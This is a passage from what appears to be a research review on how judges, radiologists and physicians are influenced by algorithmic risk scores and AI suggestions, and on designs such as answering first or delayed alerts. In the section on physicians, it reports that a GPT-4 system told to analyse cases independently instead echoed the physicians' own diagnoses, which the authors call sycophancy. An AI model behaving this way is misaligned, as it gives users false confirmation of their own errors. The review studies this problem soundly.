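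After courts adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 points. Judges who spared young defendants jail may have agreed that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend but decided that jail was too harsh a punishment. Such a decision isn't automation neglect, because the risk of reoffending doesn't determine how much punishment someone deserves.

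Both studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. According to Tulane University, Black offenders received 6% fewer alternative punishments than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. In Stevenson and Doleac's appendix, Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Adopting the score did not clearly change the racial gap statewide, though the gap seemed to widen in courts where the tick had the most influence.

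Judges also lost little information by ignoring the score, which was too weak a predictor to deserve much weight. Its AUC, the accuracy measure used in the chest X-ray study, was about 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data on each defendant, but its AUC was only 0.59.

In the 2019 draft, judges also seemed to use the score less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that they had not found it useful. Yet the share of recommendations that judges accepted hardly changed. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that 42% of the defendants whom the tool rated low-risk received an alternative sentence in 2016, compared with 44% soon after the tool's introduction. Virginia had revised the tool in the meantime, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable. Judges also had practical reasons to refuse a recommendation. In a survey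 described in *Judging Risk*, a strong majority said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The share of suggestions that judges accept does not measure how much the suggestions influence them. The clearest illustration is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first randomised trial of a risk assessment with real judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe its methods in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and Ben-Michael and colleagues published a further analysis in 2025. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates a defendant's risk before trial from nine factors and recommends conditions of release. Judges received the assessment in a randomly chosen part of the 1,891 cases and decided the others without it.

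Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without it. Suppose the tool recommends release without cash bail in 80% of cases, and judges who never see its recommendations grant it in 75%. If the decisions and recommendations were unrelated, they would match on release in 60% of cases (0.80 × 0.75) and on cash bail in another 5% (0.20 × 0.25), for 65% agreement overall. The real figure would probably be higher, since both depend on the same facts, such as a long criminal record.

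To measure a tool's influence, researchers have to calculate what it would have recommended in cases where the judge did not see its assessment, and count how often the judge agreed anyway. If judges agreed in 65% of those cases and in 70% of the cases where they saw the assessment, it would have changed about 5 decisions in 100. If the rate were 70% in both groups, judges might have ignored the assessment completely.

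The trial found that the assessment made no significant difference to the judges' errors. With the assessment, they were about as likely as without it to be lenient toward someone who then committed a new offence, and about as likely to be harsh toward someone who would not have. The same was true for men and women and for different racial groups.

As in the first COMPAS experiment, many decisions could have changed without changing the error rate. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If half the defendants were in each group, a simple comparison could miss any change smaller than about 4 percentage points. The trial would probably not have detected a fall from 30% to 27%, which would matter to a court.

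It is also unclear whether the judges should have followed the tool more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations contained more errors than the decisions of judges working alone. In particular, the tool more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have committed a new offence. Judges would have made worse decisions if they had adopted all of its recommendations.

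### When judges override or ignore a tool

Other judges do seem to lose accuracy when they depart from an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a court where judges often overrode the algorithm. Because the court assigned cases to judges at random, they could compare lenient and strict judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

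The judges in the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to different facts. For the published version of the study, from 2025, the researchers collected extra information from case reports, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. The study included only 62 judges, so only about six were successful, and the contrast is suggestive at best.

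Together with the Dane County result, this makes it hard to say in general whether judges follow algorithms too little. The answer depends on how good the algorithm is and on what information the judge has that the algorithm doesn't.

Some judges don't use the score at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found through interviews with judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania that judges largely ignored a score meant to help them with sentencing. People's own accounts are poor evidence of what influenced them, since most of the German lawyers who threw dice also called the number irrelevant. But a score can't anchor a judge who never looks at it, and an experiment that shows everyone the score can't measure how often that happens.

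Officials who prepare a risk assessment can change it before a judge hears it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied officials who administer pretrial risk assessments and found that they override the tool's recommendations for personal, professional and organisational reasons. The judge may then be responding to an official's opinion as much as to an algorithm.

### What happened when Kentucky added a recommendation

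Most courts introduce a tool's predictions and recommendations at the same time, so researchers can't tell which changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to estimate the effect of the recommendations alone.

Judges in Kentucky decide on bail by telephone, usually within a day of the arrest. A court official describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The official also fills in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which produces a score from 0 to 24. Judges heard only the resulting risk level, which was low for scores up to 5, moderate from 6 to 13 and high from 14 upward.

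A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk level, and made no recommendation for those with a high level. The score was still calculated the same way, so a judge who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

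The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of defendants had a low or moderate risk level, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to limit the recommendation to scores below 4. It could have used either cutoff with the same scores, so choosing 14 was a political decision about how much risk to accept.

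Albright first compared defendants who became subject to the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. Release without money bail rose from 31% by 15 to 17 percentage points, or about half, among defendants subject to the recommendation, relative to high-risk defendants. Decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed, so judges in Kentucky, unlike those in Virginia, did not become stricter with people who lacked a recommendation.

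The other comparison covers only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below the line without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation cannot explain that whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and prior felony convictions were more common above the line. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the increase of 6.2 points is an estimate of what the recommendation added. Only 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

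### Correcting for judges who had not used the score before

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officials had previously been free to leave out of the phone call. For some judges, both the prediction and the recommendation were therefore new, which could distort both comparisons.

To estimate how often judges had been hearing the risk level, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups got the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so any gap between them comes from the level itself.

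| Line between levels | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (recommendation on one side only) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If every judge used the level after the law, and the gap was 7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 80% as large before it, then judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the level itself was new. Albright therefore subtracts its effect in those cases:

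effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"

The effect of hearing "moderate" is unknown, but it was at most 8.1 points. Before the law, it applied in 80% of cases and could not have produced more than the 6.5-point gap, and 6.5 ÷ 0.80 is 8.1. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% over the starting rate of 16%.

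This range allows for uncertainty about the effect of the level, but not for chance variation in the 80%. The calculation depends heavily on that figure, and less than three months of data from before the law is too little data to estimate it precisely. If judges had actually used the level in only half of cases, the same reasoning would give a range from about zero to 6.2 points, though the low end is unlikely because it assumes that prior felony convictions had no effect on bail.

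In a simpler and more convincing check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Release without money bail rose by about 15 points in this group, from a starting rate of 66%. Any judge would have known that these defendants were low-risk even without the official level, so a new prediction can hardly explain the increase.

The 50% figure is an average for everyone with a low or moderate risk level, while the 30% to 40% figure applies to defendants close to the high-risk line, whom judges seldom released without money bail before the law. Because the figures describe different people, subtracting the second from the first does not show how much of the rise was due to predictions.

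### Blame, anchoring or a legal default

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but when a harmless person stays in jail because they can't pay the bail the judge set, nobody learns that release would have been safe. Judges who worry about criticism therefore have a reason to be strict. But a judge who has followed an official recommendation can say that the legislature made the rule.

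Albright turns this into a simple model in which the judge compares two expected costs:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for the misconduct

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge counts the blame for it as a loss of 10 units. Release then has an expected loss of 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, its expected loss is 1.5, and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release then cuts the loss from blame to 7 units, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant, although the estimated risk is still 20%.

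Evidence from elsewhere gives this account some support. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a mistaken release has worse consequences for a judge than a mistaken detention. A low score may have given judges a way to defend a lenient sentence if the offender committed another crime. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

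Citing a risk score presumably gives a judge little protection from blame if the public distrusts the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concern for their own legitimacy affects their use of risk scores, points out that a score that misrepresents risk can also damage the standing of the officials who rely on it.

Albright's data are strong evidence that the recommendation did not work only by informing judges about risk. They do not show that it worked because of blame, since the model compares blame only with information, and at least three other explanations would predict the same rise in releases.

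One possible explanation is anchoring. The theory of selective accessibility suggests that a judge who hears "release without money bail" before deciding may recall the facts that support release, without thinking about criticism at all. The judges had only a few minutes and no defendant in front of them, so a suggested answer could easily have influenced their decisions.

The law also created a default. Before June 2011, a judge could set money bail without explanation. Afterwards, a judge had to give a reason to set it for a low-risk defendant. Giving one took only a few words, but people often accept a default to avoid even a small effort, and having to state a reason aloud may make a judge notice that there is no good one. The tick in Virginia worked similarly. Judges there must write a justification for any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and the tick brought alternative punishment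 within them.

Finally, judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable. A judge who believes that elected lawmakers should decide this would release more people after the law, even with lifetime tenure and no fear of criticism.

If judges were anchored, the shift was a bias that better presentation might reduce. If they were deferring to the legislature, they were following the law and there was nothing to correct. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by looking at judges who face an election soon, because blame should matter more to them. They could also give judges the same recommendation and require only some of them to give a reason.

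Arithmetic errors provide better evidence that judges can follow a plainly mistaken suggestion. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which convert the facts of a case into a recommended sentence. The people who filled in the worksheets sometimes miscalculated, making the recommendation too high or too low, and actual sentences moved with these errors. An addition error carries no information about what an offender deserves, so this is close to a field version of the dice experiment. However, the judges were not necessarily anchored, since they could have trusted the worksheet and assumed the total was correct.

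### How modest the effects are

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. The trial in Dane County and the unchanged incarceration rate in Virginia both fit this conclusion. They also see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and they hope that the declining use of the score in Virginia will ease fears of automation bias.

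Albright's study, which the review does not list, fits this conclusion less well. An increase of 15 percentage points in release without money bail, from a starting rate of 31%, affects many people. The review also cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk assessments reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias.

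The effects probably vary with what the tool recommends. A recommendation that matches what judges already do can't change much, even if they follow it. Kentucky's law recommended release for almost three times as many defendants as judges had been releasing, so following it would have changed many decisions. Bail decisions are also supposed to depend on whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, whereas a judge passing sentence has to consider punishment as well, which a risk score doesn't address.

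The claim that judges do not rely on the tools too much is harder to defend, because it rests largely on how often judges override the recommendations. A judge who rejects 56% of recommendations could still be accepting the other 44% without much thought, including the bad ones. Detecting over-reliance requires cases in which the recommendation was wrong. The study of miscalculated guidelines examined such cases, and the judges' sentences did follow the errors. The overall error rate in Dane County cannot settle the question either, because it combines good and bad recommendations.

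Other officials may follow recommendations more often than judges do. Albright cites work by David Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. Their release rate fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the removal alone.

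This evidence concerns scores and short recommendations, but courts have begun to try language models that can draft a reasoned judgment. In July 2026, researchers reported on a trial of one such system, JudgeGPT, with 1,559 judges in Pakistan. They measured the judges' output but not whether judges moved toward verdicts the system suggested. A judge might finish more cases by using the system to find precedents faster or by approving its conclusions after a quick look, and the case count would not show which had happened.

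## Having the professional decide before the suggestion appears

When a judge reads an AI's proposed verdict before forming a view, nobody can later tell what the judge would have decided alone. A simple remedy is for the professional to study the case without a suggestion and record a provisional judgment, such as a diagnosis, a mark or a probability. The software displays its suggestion only after that, and the professional then confirms or revises the first judgment.

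The suggestion can't influence a provisional judgment made before it appears, although people who use the same software every day may have learned from earlier cases to judge as it does. The procedure also shows where the professional and the software disagree, so a school could ask a colleague to read any essay for which the teacher's first mark and the software's are far apart.

The procedure doesn't stop people from adopting the suggestion at the second step, and it may take longer. People who have just committed to an answer may dismiss a suggestion that would have corrected it. Others may put little effort into the first answer because they know only the second one counts.

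### Predictions of re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton tested the procedure on 531 laypeople in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. The participants read short descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again within three years. They practised on 14 cases without an algorithm, then assessed 25 with one. About half, chosen at random, saw the algorithm's estimate beside the description. The others gave their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise their own.

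If seeing the number early makes it a stronger anchor, the people who saw it at once should have ended up closer to it. They ended up further away:

| Estimates | Average distance from the algorithm's estimate |
|---|---|
| Provisional, before seeing the algorithm's | 18.8 points |
| Final, after a provisional estimate | 13.3 points |
| By people who saw the algorithm's at once | 16.1 points |

If the two groups would have given similar estimates unaided, the algorithm moved participants' estimates 5.5 points closer to its own when they had answered first, compared with 2.7 points when they saw its estimate from the start. Participants who had answered first said that the algorithm had led them to revise 59% of their risk estimates, compared with 36% in the other group. Perhaps people pay more attention to a number that appears alone, after everything else, than to one beside a paragraph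 of facts.

The extra influence made no difference to accuracy. Participants also predicted whether each person would be arrested again, and were right 57.6% of the time if they had answered first and 57.4% if they had not. The algorithm was right about 66% of the time. Answering twice increased the average time to complete all the assessments from 11.4 to 14.9 minutes.

In Green and Chen's similar experiment, people who answered first made slightly better predictions, and the racial gap in their use of the algorithm was smaller. The Pennsylvania experiment found no such gap.

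The researchers paid participants partly for accuracy, and in the group that answered twice, only the final answers counted. The researchers withheld this so that participants would take the provisional answers seriously. A hospital or court could hardly keep its staff from learning which answer counts.

### Veterinary radiologists and a red triangle

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and say which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers for the whole image before clicking a button to reveal it.

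| | AI shown at once | Provisional answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

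Agreement was high in both groups because most findings were absent from most images, and neither the AI nor the radiologists reported them. The difference is easier to see among flagged findings, but with so few radiologists, the 6-point gap is not statistically significant.

The red triangle allows a sharper test of anchoring, because AI confidence scores of 59% and 61% are almost the same evidence, but only the second came with a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. They rarely revised their answers, so most of their jump must come from differences between the findings. The other group's additional 13 points are therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 28.

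The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was 94% accurate, more accurate than either group, so these radiologists kept many wrong answers as well as right ones. Anchoring on the AI may therefore have done slightly more good than harm in this study, although the one-point difference in overall accuracy is too small to be reliable.

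The timing of the AI's flag made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported these flagged findings 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully for dangerous findings, whatever the screen showed.

Seeing that they disagreed with the AI did not make the radiologists more cautious either. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first said they would consult a colleague in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. Those who answered first also felt more slowed down by the AI, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual times varied so widely that the study could have missed a real difference.

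It is unclear why the lay people moved closer to the algorithm after answering first while the radiologists almost ignored the AI. Revising was much easier for the lay people, who had one estimate and one prediction to reconsider, than for the radiologists, who had to go back over 33 findings they had just finished. Specialists may also trust their own first reading more. But answering first doesn't always move lay people closer to the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it made people rely less on wrong AI advice.

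### Physicians who consult a language model first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis among 70 American physicians. Each had an hour for up to six written cases, working with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians could read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model could also compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

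Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their provisional answers and 82% after seeing the analysis. The true difference between the groups' final scores could plausibly be anything from a 2-point advantage for answering first to an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16).

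These physicians still took the AI into account after committing to an answer. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers, which may have made them take the second step more seriously. Some of the improvement could also have come from a second look at the case.

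The model alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors or report results separately for cases where the model was wrong. Their trial therefore can't show whether answering first protects physicians from bad advice, which is the main reason for asking them to do so.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. Of the 29 supposedly independent analyses they checked, 14 (48%) included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the model wrote its analysis without seeing any physician's answers, the figure was 1 in 29 (3%). For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, but the difference in diagnoses is hard to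 attribute to chance.

A physician who writes down a wrong diagnosis and then finds it on the model's list will naturally take this as confirmation, even if the model only repeated the physician's entry. The physician then counts the same opinion twice. Everett and colleagues connect the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

A hospital could avoid this by withholding the physician's answer from the model until the model has given its own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) proposes recording both judgments before either is shared, but presents this as an untested idea. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (2026) recommends that trainees reason first and consult AI second, but describes the expected benefit as conceptual.

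### An alert after a normal reading

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists meets to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software that displays an alert only after a radiologist has called a suspicious-looking mammogram normal. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, radiologists could see the AI's score while they read.

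The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 women. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not approving them automatically. Only follow-up can show how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

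After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Most of the 204 probably would have been missed, since they amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0.

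That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it for easy cases and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this.

The radiologists' first judgment was also less independent of the software than the alert's timing suggests. The software tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their case list before opening the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias.

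Their totals provide a rough check on this. About 5% of the examinations that the AI rated normal went to a group decision, whether or not a radiologist had used the AI software, so the tag did not obviously make radiologists less suspicious. But screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. Chance or differences between the radiologists could explain the gap, but the tag could also have led some of them to look less carefully.

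PRAIM compared screening with and without AI, and no group saw the alerts before reading, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alerts. Over the long run, radiologists could also come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a mammogram is normal, in which case the absence would itself act as a suggestion.

### AI as a second reader with a human arbiter

A clinic can go further and never show the first reader the AI's reading. In British screening, two readers assess each mammogram and arbiters settle disagreements. The AI can replace the second reader. Some testing programmes similarly combine separate human and machine essay scores.

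Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader's with the output of Google's software, and had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. The women's records covered the following 39 months, so the researchers could also count cancers that went undetected at the original screening.

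The table gives the share of cancers for which at least one reader wanted a recall, and the share that remained after arbitration:

| When the cancer was found | Two people, before | Two people, after | One person and AI, before | One person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

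Overall, one person and the AI did about as well as two people. They caught 49.2% of all these cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The AI had flagged many more of the later cancers, but the arbiters rejected most of those warnings. In total, they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

The arbiters had good reasons to reject many of the warnings, even though this looks like automation neglect. Radiologists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had not marked the right place. The published rates imply that the arbiters overruled recalls for about 3,900 women without cancer and about 117 with it, counting warnings from both the AI and the first reader. So only about 3% of the women whose recall they overruled had a cancer that was found within the follow-up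 period, compared with 1.6% of all the women screened. Arbiters who were better at choosing which warnings to reject might have caught some of those cancers, but accepting every warning would have caused thousands more false alarms.

Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, so replacing a reader with the AI saved less time than one might expect. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, total reading time falls by about 40%.

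Separate first readings do not make the arbiters independent. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) explains that the arbiters saw the first reader's opinion beside the AI's output and the areas the AI had highlighted. Either opinion could have anchored them. Arbiters could record a provisional judgment before seeing either opinion, but this would lengthen the slowest part of the process.

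Human second readers are not always independent either. In British screening they may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. In the experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the marks that a person or an AI had made, and they corrected 20 of the first reader's 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms. Nobody read the same images without the marks, so some of the uncorrected errors may have been hard cases. Second readers corrected errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew whether the marks came from a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not.

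Clinics can also keep both human readers and add AI as an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) tested this in a working screening service, where the AI flagged 1,345 cases for additional arbitration. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. They read about 90% of the flagged cases at least as quickly as a routine mammogram, and often dismissed the AI's flags after looking at the women's earlier images.

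The first readers in Warren and colleagues' study had worked without AI, years before the experiment. In daily use, a first reader would know that software was going to check the same mammogram and might look less carefully, even without seeing the software's output. The EDITH trial could test whether this happens. It will compare AI tools at 30 sites, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

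## Changing or withholding what is shown

Besides asking professionals for a provisional judgment before they see an AI's suggestion, designers can change what is shown. They can delay the suggestion, hide it behind a button, show evidence without a verdict, replace a single number with a range, or withhold the suggestion in some cases. Most tests of these designs used lay people recruited online, so the few with clinicians are especially valuable.

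### Having to wait or ask

Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for a suggestion, or press a button to see it, may form an opinion first. Researchers call these delays and extra steps cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick, automatic response and push the person to think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them on 199 lay people. The participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button or answer first. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove:

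| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs undid a little less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions but did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. So the designs seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good suggestions too, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

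About 45 people tried each design, which is too few to show whether making people wait for the AI's suggestion works better than making them ask for it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. In general, the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

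In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians watched videos about injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some videos, an AI recommendation appeared only after the spoken description had ended. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

Clinicians who had already chosen the right answer switched in only 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation then appeared. But clinicians corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers after a correct recommendation. In a third of the decisions, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. No group saw the recommendation from the start, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the delay itself contributed.

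In routine work, the main drawback of a delay is the time it adds. The German screening radiologists described earlier spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that software had tagged as normal. A 30-second wait would nearly double that, even if they read the image while waiting.

### More time where the AI is unsure

A hospital or school could reserve the extra time for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) tested this with lay people who predicted whether students would pass a course.

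In the first experiment, 47 participants saw an AI's prediction for each student and had to spend 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on the case. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected these errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected the AI's other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

Röseler and colleagues found no such effect of time on ordinary anchoring. The results may differ because Rastogi's participants had ten facts to read about each student, so extra time gave them more evidence as well as more chance to adjust. But in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. Extra time may help people reconsider whichever answer came first.

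In Rastogi's second experiment, with 479 lay participants, some people had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise:

| | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 61.9% | 43.8% |

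Reallocating time made almost no difference by itself. Also showing the AI's confidence helped people reject its errors when that confidence was low, but no group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so showing it may account for the whole improvement. Even with both changes, people were 18 points less accurate on these cases than people without AI.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the extra time may also have led people to distrust the AI. People who got extra time only for the AI's least confident predictions, without knowing why, followed its confident ones slightly less often than people who got equal time for every prediction (84% against 88%).

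The method also requires an AI that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. When Corsi and colleagues asked language models how confident they were in the marks they gave university assignments, the answers were uninformative.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing the AI's recommendation and illustrates the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision to make and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Software modelled on Prudence would let a doctor name pneumonia and heart failure as possibilities, then list the findings that support or count against each.

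A doctor who sees no recommendation can't fixate on one or reject one out of distrust. Miller recommends this approach for important but infrequent decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A difficult diagnosis fits that description better than grading hundreds of essays a week.

A list of evidence can still imply a recommendation. If the screen shows six findings in favour of pneumonia and one against, few doctors will fail to see which diagnosis it supports. The software also selects which findings to list, and one of Mastrianni's clinicians worried that a summary could emphasise the wrong ones.

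*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the proposal that measures how strongly each piece of evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, but they also ignored good help slightly more often.

The benefit may come from people having to draw the conclusion themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked lay people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Some saw only a relevant fact, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat". Compared with their performance on an earlier question about the same fact, they made 42% of the improvement still possible, versus 16% for people without help.

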